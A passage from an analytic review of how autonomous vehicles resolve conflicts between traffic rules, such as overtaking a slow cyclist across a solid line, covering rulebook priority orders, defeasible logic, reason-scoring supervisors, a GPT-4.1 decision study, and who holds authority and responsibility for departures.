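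The planner therefore needs more information, which designers can supply as a further rule. In one of their examples, Censi and colleagues put a rule against paths that end at an obstacle above the rule on lane keeping. If a blockage rule like this sits between the rule on clearance and the rule on crossing the line, waiting behind the lorry violates it, but following the cyclist doesn't, because the cyclist keeps moving. The AV then passes the lorry and stays behind the cyclist. This result depends on how designers define a blockage. If they counted anything slower than 25 km/h, the AV could overtake the cyclist with the rules in the same order.

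Designers can also specify when a rule applies. In the list of 12 rules that Halder and colleagues use, the rule to keep traffic flowing does not apply when a slow vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and the rule to keep a safe distance is suspended for about 2 seconds after another car cuts in. Staying in lane ranks sixth and keeping to a schedule ranks last, so an AV using this list would presumably stay behind the cyclist.

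A more drastic method is to change the order of the rules with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing AVs, sorts rules into groups such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and reorders the groups for different driving contexts. It offers its own orders only as baselines. An AV could rank progress above the rule against crossing the line whenever it meets a broken-down lorry, but this would in effect be an exception to that rule.

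Halder and colleagues warn that writing down every combination of conflicting rules in advance is cumbersome and often intractable. This is a good reason to use a priority order for conflicts nobody foresaw. A written exception is clearer for foreseeable conflicts, such as those caused by slow cyclists and broken-down lorries.

### Rules with stated exceptions

Defeasible deontic logic is a formal language for rules with exceptions. "Deontic" means it deals with what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. "Defeasible" means a conclusion can lapse when a stronger rule applies. A simplified version of the British rule on solid lines could look like this.

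- r₁: solid line ⇒ crossing forbidden
- r₂: solid line, cyclist at 10 mph or less, road clear ⇒ crossing permitted
- r₃: solid line, stationary vehicle, road clear ⇒ crossing permitted
- r₂ > r₁ and r₃ > r₁

The software collects the rules whose conditions hold. A conclusion stands if at least one of these rules supports it and a stronger one defeats every rule against it. Behind a cyclist at 12 mph, only r₁ applies, so the AV may not cross. If the cyclist slows to 9 mph, r₂ also applies and defeats r₁, so the AV may cross. If a bend then hides the road ahead, the AV can no longer establish that the road is clear, so r₂ no longer applies and r₁ again prohibits crossing.

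A default rule should work this way, and it stays in force when information is missing. Exceptions can also have exceptions. A fourth rule that forbids crossing when a police officer signals the driver to wait could defeat r₂ and r₃.

The logic and the rulebook work well together because the logic determines whether the AV may cross the line, and the rulebook counts a crossing as a violation only when it is not permitted. If the road is clear and the cyclist is riding at 9 mph, the wide overtake scores 0 on the line rule, and the AV chooses it because it makes more progress. If the cyclist is riding at 12 mph, crossing is not permitted, so the AV follows, with the same four rules in the same order.

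In *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues apply the logic to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, which they chose because the rules contain both exceptions and vague terms. *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle* encodes the rules as obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Vague terms such as a "clear view" must also be related to the distances and speeds a sensor measures, so *Driving-Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle according to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* adds an ontology, a structured vocabulary that describes the vehicle's behaviour and surroundings in a form the rules can be applied to.

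*Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* reports 40 experiments on eight realistic traffic scenarios and calls the approach promising. Eight scenarios are enough to show that the method can handle exceptions, but far too few to show that it would apply the law correctly across a whole road network.

*Mind the Gaps* (2025) tries to make such rules readable for people too by encoding the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can execute. Drivers and cars could then work from the same text. The Code's instruction to wait for a "safe gap" translates easily, but somebody still has to define what makes a gap safe.

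The logic only classifies manoeuvres as permitted or forbidden. When every path breaks a rule, the planner still has to compare violations, starting with the highest-ranked rule.

### Do people agree with the order?

*The Reasonable Crowd* (2021) is the largest comparison of a rulebook with human judgement in the work discussed here. Helou, Dusi and colleagues, who mostly worked at the AV company Motional, created 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and picked the more reasonable driving. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs.

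Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these answers. It did not decide 118 of the pairs, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. Its choice matched the crowd's on 78.9 per cent of the rest. The researchers used a small decision tree to settle the undecided pairs and compared the result with models trained on the answers.

| Model | Agreement with the crowd |
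|---|---|
| Random forest, which is hard to interpret | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum of violations | 79.1% |
| Rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |

The rulebook did about as well as the other interpretable models, even though nobody had fitted its order to the data. With the decision tree, it matched the majority on 86.8 per cent of the clearest pairs, but on only 57.4 per cent of the pairs where the crowd was almost evenly split, which is barely better than chance. An ordering can therefore reproduce judgements that most people find obvious, but it is a poor guide to public opinion in ambiguous situations, where people disagree.

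A model can be accurate on average and still get the most serious case wrong. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Twenty-nine of 34 participants thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable, and the rulebook agreed because it put collisions with vulnerable road users at the top. The random forest and the logistic regression both chose hitting the pedestrian. Anyone can see from the rulebook that it will not make this mistake.

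The scenarios included no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and the other road users did not react to the car. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. The study therefore cannot show whether the public would rank obeying a double yellow line above avoiding a delay behind a cyclist.

### Tiny violations of important rules

One pair of videos in the study shows a weakness of strict ordering. In one, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook put driving on the correct side above clearance, so it ranked the close pass higher, but all 14 participants chose the video in which the car strayed over the line.

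The experts may have put the two rules in the wrong order, but the same problem can occur with a sensible order. In a lane 3.95 metres wide, the AV could pass the cyclist with 1.45 metres of clearance and without touching the line. The four-rule planner would instead follow the cyclist for 20 minutes, because a 5-centimetre shortfall in clearance outranks any amount of delay.

Ignoring small differences can make the planner's ranking of options circular. Suppose the clearance rule ignores differences under 10 centimetres, and the AV has three ways to pass.

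| Path | Missing clearance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 minutes |
| B | 8 centimetres | 10 minutes |
| C | 16 centimetres | 0 |

Path B beats path A because they count as tied on clearance and B is quicker. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because it has 16 centimetres more clearance, which is too much to ignore, so no path is best.

Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation that is below a threshold, and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, works this idea out for uncertain outcomes. Each rule has a measure of risk and an acceptable level, and the planner counts only the excess,

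eᵢ = max(0, qᵢ − γᵢ),

where qᵢ is the risk of breaking rule i and γᵢ the acceptable level. With γ at 10 centimetres for clearance, A and B have no excess and C has 6 centimetres, so B wins and there is no cycle. The threshold applies to each path by itself and not to the difference between two paths.

Thresholds matter even more for the collision rule. Without one, the planner would usually choose based on tiny differences in risk and rarely consider the line or the delay. The maximum acceptable risk discussed earlier under safety can serve as this threshold.

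The cutoff is still sharp, though. The planner now treats a gap of 1.40 metres as equal to one of 1.50, but it still ranks a gap of 1.39 metres as worse than any delay. A generous threshold can also make a rule ineffective even if its rank stays the same. If the line rule tolerated 1 metre, the wide overtake would not exceed the threshold, and the AV would cross the line whenever that saved time. Reviewers of a rulebook have to read the thresholds as carefully as the order.

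### What strict ordering costs in computing time

The obvious way to apply a strict order is to find the lowest possible violation of the top rule, hold it fixed, and repeat the search for the next rule down. With 12 rules this takes 12 searches. Halder and colleagues tested this on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection also used for the Munich risk planner. The method took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios, because no sampled path met the violation levels fixed for the higher rules.

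Their own method needs only one search. It sorts each rule violation into a numbered interval and joins the numbers, with the most important rule in the leading digits. A path with levels 0, 2 and 7 becomes 027, which beats 100 even though the second path does better on the lower rules. The software uses binary digits instead of decimal ones. The method took 0.38 seconds on average, and when the older method also found a solution, the two solutions were nearly identical in quality. Because of the intervals, very small differences within a rule no longer affect the planner's choice.

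Still, 0.38 seconds is nearly four times too long for a car that makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, and the researchers measured that time on a powerful workstation.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that reaches that speed by giving up strict priority. The prototype, built mainly at the truck automation company Torc Robotics, sorts rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. It squares each violation and multiplies the result by the tier's weight. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints.

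The weights span a factor of 100 million, so the planner usually sacrifices the lower tiers. But it squares each violation, so small ones add little to the penalty. If the weight is 100 million for safety and 1 for efficiency, going 1 millimetre past the safety margin at the road's edge adds 100,000,000 × 0.001² = 100 points. A following gap that is 10 metres too short also adds 100 points. Most people would accept the first violation to avoid the second, and a strict order would forbid it. But a large enough gain in a lower tier can also outweigh a higher-tier violation that matters, and Hajieghrary and colleagues state that their design does not guarantee a strict order.

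They tested the planner on 150 scenarios from recorded Waymo traffic. With a time limit on the computation, the median plan took 28 milliseconds and the slowest took 104. Without the limit, the slowest took 5.74 seconds. About 12 per cent of plans reached the limit, and for those the car used the best path found by then.

Averaged over 16 safety and regulatory rules, the planner's compliance was 0.04 percentage points lower than the recorded human driver's, which is practically no difference. But compliance fell by 2.3 points for the speed limit and by 2.1 for staying on the drivable surface, mainly in the scenarios where the planner's path differed most from the human's. The planner had no counterpart for 12 of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including stopping at stop signs, yielding at crosswalks and keeping out of other lanes. The results therefore provide little evidence of how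 it would treat a double yellow line.

Both planners look 3 seconds ahead, but overtaking the cyclist takes more than 5. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a short horizon can force a violation. An AV overtaking a long truck complies with every rule until it nears a no-overtaking sign. By then it has no room to finish or drop back, so it has to break the rule. A minimum-violation planner would correctly choose the least bad breach at that point, but a car that had looked further ahead would have returned to its lane well before the sign.

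Another way to deal with limited time is Wongpiromsarn's algorithm, which divides the possible driving policies into regions and discards those that cannot contain the best one. Whenever it stops, it returns a policy and a proven bound on how far each rule's excess risk could be from the best achievable. This works only if engineers know in advance how quickly the risk can change as the policy changes, which is hard to guarantee in real traffic.

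### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, too many for a public body to debate one by one, so Censi and colleagues propose sorting the rules into about a dozen groups, which leaves 66 pairs of groups to rank.

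They put human safety at the top and regard the other priorities among groups as open to discussion. In their view, the priorities that concern safety and liability should be set in national or global regulations after a public debate, not by engineers. Manufacturers could settle the remaining choices as "implementation details".

One rulebook experiment shows why the company should not decide where liability ranks among the rules. An AV is driving at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards it, and it cannot avoid a collision. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the AV swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and hits the other vehicle more slowly. If the rulebook gives priority to avoiding collisions that are the AV's fault, the AV stays in its lane and hits harder. The second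 order can be defended because the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong, but it also protects the manufacturer in court.

Censi and colleagues prove that a manufacturer can extend a regulator's rulebook in three ways without reversing any preference the regulator has set. It can rank rules the regulator left unranked, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules at the bottom. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and check that each manufacturer's longer one extends it only in these ways.

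This safeguard covers only the rules that the regulator has ranked against each other. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm first turns a partial order into a complete list, which is mathematically valid because the best path under the complete list is also undominated under the original order. In the cyclist scenario, however, a company could rank progress above the rule against crossing the line, cross for convenience everywhere, and still comply with a regulator's rulebook that left the two unranked. Regulators can leave comfort and fuel use to the manufacturer, but they need to rank every pair of rules whose conflict puts people outside the car at risk, and to write the exceptions themselves.

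## Scoring human reasons while driving

A planner can follow every rule in its rulebook and still treat people badly. If no rule covers following distance, an AV can drive 5 metres behind a cyclist for ten minutes without breaking any, while the cyclist gets more uneasy and the passenger more impatient. Researchers at Delft therefore proposed scoring, at every moment, how well the AV's driving satisfies each person's reasons. Researchers at Stanford had earlier tried to express moral theories in the mathematics of vehicle control.

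### Duties as constraints, outcomes as costs

In their chapter *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016, first published in 2015), Gerdes and Thornton match two kinds of moral theory with two tools of control engineering. Consequentialism corresponds to a planner's search for the lowest total cost. Deontology, which judges an action by whether it respects certain duties, corresponds to hard constraints.

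Their starting point is a cost function for driving down the middle of a lane,

J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|,

where e(i) is the distance from the desired path at moment i, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. A larger C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path.

Gerdes and Thornton would make avoiding collisions a constraint, so the car steers as sharply as it must. They advise against using a huge penalty for hitting a pedestrian instead, because the calculation can become unstable and produce abrupt steering when some penalties are many orders of magnitude larger than others. Adding up penalties also suggests that smooth steering can be traded against a pedestrian's life.

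Gerdes and Thornton also doubt that a car could minimize the total harm of a crash, because it would need to know far more about the people around it than its sensors can detect. A car that tried might also steer towards a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, an example they take from Goodall, and so punish people for protecting themselves. They propose three simpler rules, in order of priority: do not hit a pedestrian or cyclist, do not hit another vehicle unless this is the only way to obey the first rule, and do not hit any other object unless one of the first two rules requires it. The car only has to recognize what kind of thing is in front of it. In a rare unavoidable crash, it might wreck an expensive vehicle to spare a pedestrian a bruise, but they think society might accept this in return for a clear priority on human life.

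Sometimes no path meets all the constraints. Engineers can then use soft constraints, which hold as long as a solution exists and otherwise turn into very high penalties. The sizes of these penalties determine which constraint the vehicle violates first.

Gerdes and Thornton observe that drivers cross double yellow lines to pass double-parked cars and routinely exceed speed limits a little. They conclude that traffic rules are better modelled as costs than as constraints. In their simulations, an obstacle blocks the AV's lane on a road with a shoulder. If the lane edges are hard limits, the car stops and blocks the traffic behind it. If crossing the centre line carries a low penalty, as in a passing zone, the car goes round on the left when no traffic is coming. It can use the shoulder if the opposite lane is too dangerous.

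This works well for a blocked lane, but behind the cyclist it has the same weakness with long delays as the toy planner. Gerdes and Thornton partly address this by saying that the penalty should stay high where the car cannot see oncoming traffic in time, however much mobility is at stake. On a straight, empty road, the late passenger's car would still pass the cyclist. Their evidence from human drivers also shows only what people habitually do.

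Thornton, Pan and colleagues continued this line of work at Stanford in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017). However, both the constraints and the costs represent the people affected by a manoeuvre only indirectly, as things to avoid or as reasons for a weight.

### Three running scores

The Delft supervision framework, which Suryana and colleagues presented in July 2025, gives each of three people a separate score. It adds a supervisor and leaves the path planner and controller described earlier largely unchanged.

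1. At every time step, it calculates a reason score between 0 and 1 for the road policymaker, the cyclist and the driver.
2. It compares each score with a threshold of 0.7.
3. If any score is lower, it tells the planner to look for a new path. The planner can then temporarily lower its penalty for areas that traffic rules forbid, such as the opposite lane.
4. The controller follows the new path, and the supervisor continues to calculate the scores.

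With the constant of 0.2 that Suryana and colleagues use throughout, the scores for keeping to the lane, the cyclist's safety and comfort, and the driver's progress are

policymaker = e^(−0.2·x),

cyclist = e^(−0.2·(8 − d)) · e^(−0.2·(t_c − 5)),

driver = e^(−0.2·(t_d − 10)).

Here x is how far the car is over the centre line and d is its distance from the cyclist, both in metres. The times t_c and t_d are the total seconds the car has spent within 8 metres and 12 metres of the cyclist, respectively. Each factor equals 1 until the car passes the relevant limit, such as 5 seconds for the cyclist's patience. Each time factor also returns to 1 whenever the car is beyond the corresponding distance.

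(The paper prints the cyclist's distance factor with the opposite sign. At 2 metres this would give a score of about 3.3, although no score should exceed 1, and a closer pass would score even higher. The same group's next paper prints the sign the right way round.)

The policymaker's score is 0.7 when the car is about 1.8 metres over the line, and the driver's score is 0.7 after about 11.8 seconds of close following. The cyclist's score depends on both distance and time, and the table shows it for a car that keeps a steady gap behind the cyclist.

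| Gap behind the cyclist | Cyclist's score falls below 0.7 | Driver's score falls below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | At once | After 11.8 seconds |
| 7 metres | After 5.8 seconds | After 11.8 seconds |
| 10 metres | Never | After 11.8 seconds |
| 15 metres | Never | Never |

Surprisingly, the AV in the bottom row, which stays 15 metres behind the cyclist, satisfies all three scores for the whole trip, even if the trip takes 40 minutes instead of 20. The driver's score is supposed to represent the wish to arrive quickly, but it measures only how long the car has been close to the cyclist. A designer who cared about lateness would have to score the expected delay instead.

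Setting the numbers also involves moral choices that are easy to miss. Because the constant is 0.2 for both metres and seconds, driving 1 metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score as much as waiting one second beyond the limit lowers the driver's. Nothing in the research on cyclists or drivers supports that equivalence. Suryana and colleagues took the distances and times from empirical studies, but a 2026 paper from the same group puts the limits at 10 seconds for the cyclist and 15 for the driver, which would delay the driver's trigger by five seconds.

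The paper justifies the exponential curve with the finding that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. That finding is about how people judge probabilities, so it only weakly supports a formula about patience and distance. The paper does say other designers can adjust both the limits and the constant.

### Seventeen seconds saved

Suryana and colleagues tested the supervisor in one simulated scene, with a slow cyclist ahead on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowed down and sped up, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, the cyclist's went up and down but fell overall, and the driver's dropped almost to zero.

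With the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist for about 11 seconds. At 11.5 seconds the supervisor triggered replanning, and the planner found a path through the opposite lane. The car overtook, returned to its lane and reached the goal after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores fell during the manoeuvre and recovered to 1 afterwards.

The reported trigger was the driver's score. With the printed constants, that score could not have been below 0.74 after 11.5 seconds, even if the car had been close to the cyclist from the start. The difference is small and may come from a setting the paper does not list.

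The experiment shows that the mechanism works, because a falling score led to a different path, but not that the new path was better for anyone except the driver. The three scores also leave out oncoming drivers. The planner still tries to avoid colliding with them, but it has no score for their reasons that could fall when the AV enters their lane.

### Impatience as a reason to break a rule

In this simulation, the AV crossed into a forbidden lane because its driver had waited too long. The same group's guidelines, discussed earlier, require a departure from traffic rules to serve more than the occupants' convenience. Suryana and colleagues mention that the cyclist had also been waiting, but the rule they programmed does not check for this. Any one score below 0.7 triggers the planner's response, which is the same whether the cyclist is frightened or the driver is tired of waiting.

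The supervisor could be consistent with the guidelines if designers separated the reasons for seeking another path from the reasons that justify entering the opposite lane. A driver's boredom is a good reason to seek another path. The planner could first search with the full penalty on the opposite lane and consider dropping back, turning off or pulling over. It would lower the penalty only if a reason on an approved list applied, such as a blocked lane or a danger to someone.

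In the simulated scene, this search would easily have found a solution, because dropping back to more than 12 metres restores the cyclist's and the driver's scores to 1 without breaking any rule. The driver would not arrive any sooner, though, which is another sign that the score does not reflect what the driver wants.

### An overtake that fails the test

The supervisor treats the current path as unacceptable when a score is below 0.7, but overtaking lowers two of the scores. A car that passes the cyclist at 2 metres, which most cyclists would consider generous, gives a distance factor of about 0.30. It would have to pass at more than 6.2 metres to keep the factor at 0.7 or above.

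No such pass is possible on a road with two 3-metre lanes, where even the widest pass fails for two of the three people. If the cyclist takes up half a metre at one edge and a 2-metre-wide AV drives along the other, the gap between them is 3.5 metres and the cyclist's score is at most 0.41. The centre of the AV is 2 metres over the line, which lowers the policymaker's score to 0.67.

Suryana and colleagues also formally define the AV's task as finding the path that minimizes an objective function while keeping every score at or above its threshold at every moment. With their numbers, that definition rules out overtaking on this road and keeps the AV well behind the cyclist. The simulated AV could overtake only because the supervisor uses the thresholds to trigger a new search but does not require the new path to meet them.

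If the rule is taken literally, the supervisor should also request another path while the car is beside the cyclist. This may be harmless if the planner finds the same path again. But if the planner restores the full penalty for the opposite lane mid-manoeuvre, the car might try to return to its lane too early. Suryana and colleagues report the fall in the scores but don't discuss a second replanning.

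Part of the problem is that the same distance limit applies to following a cyclist and passing one. Eight metres is reasonable for following but too long for passing. A separate sideways limit of 1.5 metres would give the 2-metre pass a distance factor of 1. With the same constant, a pass at half a metre would score 0.82, which is too high, so the constant would also have to rise.

The rest of the problem would remain, because any overtake here raises the driver's score by lowering the policymaker's. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger "does not resolve value conflicts", and they leave the choice between alternative paths to future work. The supervisor is best understood as an alarm. Because it cannot determine whose reasons matter more, it should not by itself reduce the penalty for entering a forbidden lane.

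### Choosing between the alternatives

The group's next paper supplies a method for choosing. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, keep the 0.7 alarm. When it goes off, their software generates several candidate paths and scores each one as

S = B(w) · Σ wᵢ · Fᵢ,

where Fᵢ is person i's average reason score along the path and wᵢ is that person's weight. The weights add up to 1. B(w) is a balance factor, which equals 1 when everybody has the same weight, falls as the weights become more unequal, and reaches 0 if anyone has no weight at all.

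The test scene has a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, two lanes 3.5 metres wide, a speed limit of 30 km/h and no oncoming traffic. The AV can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist much more weight favoured the large gap, and doing the same for the policymaker favoured staying behind.

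Equal weights favour the closest pass, which is worrying because the cyclist bears the danger. Averaging over time probably explains much of this result. Suppose a path lasts 20 seconds, and the cyclist's score is 0.3 for the 2 seconds when the car is alongside and 1 the rest of the time. The average is 0.93. If the path lasts 60 seconds, the average rises to 0.98, although the pass is just as dangerous. A small gap also keeps the car nearer to its own lane, which raises the policymaker's score.

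Designers could instead use a person's lowest score along the path, much as the Munich planner uses the highest risk. They could also discard any path where the cyclist's safety falls below a fixed limit and apply the weights only to the rest. Either change would bring the method closer to the Delft experts' view that the cyclist's safety comes first, a priority that a plain weighted sum cannot guarantee.

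The balance factor does not solve the problem either. Suryana and colleagues introduced it so that the AV would not ignore anyone, but for a given set of weights it multiplies every path's score by the same number and so cannot change which path wins. If the cyclist's weight is 0.01, all the scores shrink, and the AV still picks a path that almost ignores the cyclist. If the weight is 0, every path scores 0 and the AV has no basis for choosing at all. (For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the formula gives a factor of 0.40, while the paper states 0.487. The winning path is the same with either figure.)

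The factor also treats equal weights as the ideal, which the expert interviews do not support. Suryana and colleagues list equal weighting as a limitation and call for a principled way to set the weights. They found that small changes in the weights could abruptly switch the preferred path, so it matters who sets them and how.

The method is more convincing as an inspection tool. Without seeing the car's source code, a regulator could take the path the car chose, calculate which weights would have favoured it, and ask the manufacturer whether it intended those weights. The calculation would give a range of weights, because many sets can favour the same path, but it would still reveal a car that consistently behaves as if the passenger mattered most.

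### Augmented utilitarianism

Another proposal scores kinds of good and harm instead of people. Augmented utilitarianism is a framework for building the "ethical goal functions" that Reed and colleagues wanted legislators to set. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) introduced it to help society control advanced AI systems, arguing that a function that ignores context could lead a machine to violate people's moral intuitions. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, apply it to driving. In its simplest form, the function is

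U = Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(Aᵢ),

where each Aᵢ is an attribute of the situation, such as physical harm, legality or time of arrival, uᵢ converts it into a value, and wᵢ is its weight.

Under ordinary utilitarianism, an action's score depends only on how well off people end up. In the augmented version, the score also depends on attributes of the action, such as whether it is legal, and of the agent, such as damage to the car itself. Including an attribute does not imply that it is morally correct. A public authority appoints people called experiencers to represent society and judge which attributes matter, and engineers update the scoring function as views change.

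Gros and colleagues tried out the first step of this process with 100 participants. The researchers adapted an initial set of 11 attributes from medical ethics, which has long dealt with how to allocate scarce treatments among patients. Participants read pairs of traffic scenarios, one critical, with a high probability of harm, and one from ordinary driving. They rated the relevance of each attribute in each scenario from 1 to 5, explained their ratings and could suggest more attributes.

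They added environmental harm and energy efficiency. Four attributes also differed significantly in relevance between critical and ordinary situations: physical harm, psychological harm, the legality of the AV's action and the preservation of the car. Gros and colleagues conclude that the weights may have to change with how critical a situation is.

That conclusion may be premature. Physical harm can seem more relevant in a critical situation only because it is more likely there, and a function that multiplies harm by its probability already accounts for this without changing any weight. Relevance ratings also don't tell an engineer what the weights should be. If people rate legality 4 and time of arrival 3, the engineer still doesn't know how many minutes of delay, if any, would justify crossing a line on the road.

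Gros and colleagues also recruited all their participants on campus, and all were between 18 and 34, so the sample was not typical of road users. As with the Moral Machine, the answers may reflect prejudices. In one scenario, an AV with failed brakes is heading for a cashier and a lawyer, to test whether people consider a person's profession relevant. Gros and colleagues included such controversial attributes so that participants could reject them, but if a community did not reject them, a purely descriptive framework would have no grounds for leaving them out.

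The table compares the two methods for the AV behind the cyclist.

| | Delft path scoring | Augmented utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | The policymaker, the cyclist and the driver | Attributes such as harm, legality and time |
| The oncoming driver | Missing unless designers add a fourth person | Counts under physical harm, if the car estimates it |
| Where the weights come from | An open question | Public judgement, under a public authority |
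| How the scores combine | A weighted sum | In the simplest form, a weighted sum |

Designers are less likely to forget a person if they score attributes, but they can see who loses more easily if they score people. They could do both by estimating each attribute separately for everyone affected. Both methods end in a weighted sum, so they still need a fixed limit on risk and a short list of acceptable reasons for breaking a rule. These constraints matter because *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) suggests that ethical goal functions could guide an AV when breaking a road rule is preferable.

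### Do language models respond to the reasons they are given?

In *CARE-Drive*, the Delft group (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) reused the cyclist scene but replaced the supervisor with vision-language models. They asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether the AV should overtake or stay behind, to test whether reasons change the decision itself or only the model's explanation of it.

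Without any stated reasons, all three models chose to stay behind every time. The researchers then added the thirteen categories from the expert interviews, with instructions to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the other reasons against each other. They ran each combination of model and instructions 30 times. The largest model chose to overtake in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when also instructed to reason in steps or compare the two options. The smallest never chose to overtake without these extra instructions, and did so in 8 or 11 runs with them, depending on which was used.

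This shows that the instructions affected the decision, but not which reasons did, because the researchers always supplied all thirteen together. They also counted overtaking as the right answer on the grounds that a clear majority of experts had recommended it, although only some of the experts had said what the AV should do.

The second part of the test is closer to the tracking condition. The researchers added an oncoming car to the scene and varied five factors to see whether the decision changed. The table gives their statistical model's predicted chance of overtaking when one factor changes and the others stay at their starting values.

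| Situation | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point: oncoming car 1.7 seconds away, nobody behind, passenger not in a hurry, 12 seconds behind the cyclist, no limit on the explanation | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| A vehicle waiting behind the AV | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

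(The starting figure is probably too high, since the language model rarely overtook when the oncoming car was so close.)

The effect of the oncoming car is in the right direction, and taking account of a vehicle behind is at least defensible. The time spent behind the cyclist made no significant difference, although it triggers the Delft supervisor. Overtaking was less likely when a passenger was in a hurry. This is odd even if a passenger's hurry should not count, because it should then have no effect on the decision.

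The clearest failure is that limiting how many sentences the model could write in its explanation changed its decision more reliably than most changes in the traffic did. That limit has no bearing on whether to pass a cyclist. In one set of 30 runs with the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the model chose to overtake 93 per cent of the time when it could write freely and never when it had to be brief. When it could write freely, it also chose to overtake less often on an empty road, at 77 per cent, than with that car approaching.

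Suryana and colleagues see the results as evidence that the model responds to reasons, though unevenly. The results seem to support a more modest conclusion, that the model responds to some relevant facts but also to at least one irrelevant fact, so it does not yet meet the tracking condition. Newer models may do better. The researchers left out GPT-5.2, which was already available, because of access and cost, but their method would work with any model.

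People can also judge whether a car responds to their reasons. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports with measurements of their behaviour in a driving simulator. It compares shared steering, in which the driver and the software steer together through forces on the wheel, with handing control back and forth. A similar experiment could test reason scores, which this study does not do. Cyclists on a simulator could rate their unease while a car follows and then passes them, and researchers could check whether the ratings worsen at the distances and times where the formulas reach 0.7.

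## Who may permit a departure and who answers for it

Rule orders and reason scores help a planner compare paths, but they don't authorise an AV to cross a double yellow line. That authority can lie with the legislator, a regulator who approves the software, a remote operator, or the vehicle's own software. An oncoming driver hurt in the manoeuvre will want to know which of them made the decision and who is accountable for it.

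### Four places for the authority

| Who permits the departure | How | How long before | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Writes an exception into the traffic rules | Years | Cannot foresee every situation |
| Regulator | Approves the manufacturer's policy on departures | Months | Depends largely on the manufacturer's evidence |
| Remote human | Releases a single manoeuvre | Seconds to minutes | Sees only what the car transmits, and may be busy |
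| Vehicle's software | Compares the reasons and risks itself | A fraction of a second | Nobody checks the decision before the car acts |

Decision-makers further down the table know more about the road but have less public authority. A legislator can allow all drivers to pass slow cyclists, but does so without having seen the particular bend ahead of the car. Voters have had no say in the software's weights, although the software may have measured the gap to the nearest centimetre.

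Who can permit a departure depends partly on how much time there is. Only the software can act quickly enough when a child runs into the road, but when the vehicle is behind a cyclist, there is time to ask a person.

The four can also share the work. For a broken-down lorry, the legislator could accept a blocked lane as a reason to cross, and the regulator could approve the length of clear road the car needs. A remote worker could confirm that the lorry isn't just waiting at a red light, and the software could measure the gap.

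### The tracing condition

Sharing a decision can leave nobody responsible for it. Meaningful human control therefore includes a tracing condition as well as the tracking condition. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must be able to understand its capabilities and the possible effects of its use. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects because of their role.

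This idea also comes from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. A drunk driver who can no longer react to a red light is still responsible for running it, because we can trace the failure to his decision, while sober, to drink before driving. With an AV, we may trace the failure to someone who was never in the car, such as the engineer who set the required sight distance or the manager who sent the fleet onto that road.

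An organisation can easily fail to meet the condition even if no one behaves badly. Suppose the engineers who understand the planner never learn where the cars will drive, the operator knows the roads but not how the planner works, and the remote worker has a grainy picture and ten seconds to decide whether to press a button. After a crash, each of them could truthfully say that they were in no position to foresee it.

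A person can meet the condition without following every calculation in a neural network. Someone who knows that the car often misses motorcycles beyond 100 metres at dusk understands the risk of approving crossings at dusk.

Assigning legal liability for a crash is easier than tracing the crash to someone who could have prevented it. A law can make a car's owner pay for every crash, even an owner who knows nothing about planning software. Victims need such a rule, but the owner may have had no way of preventing the harm.

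### Germany: stop and ask

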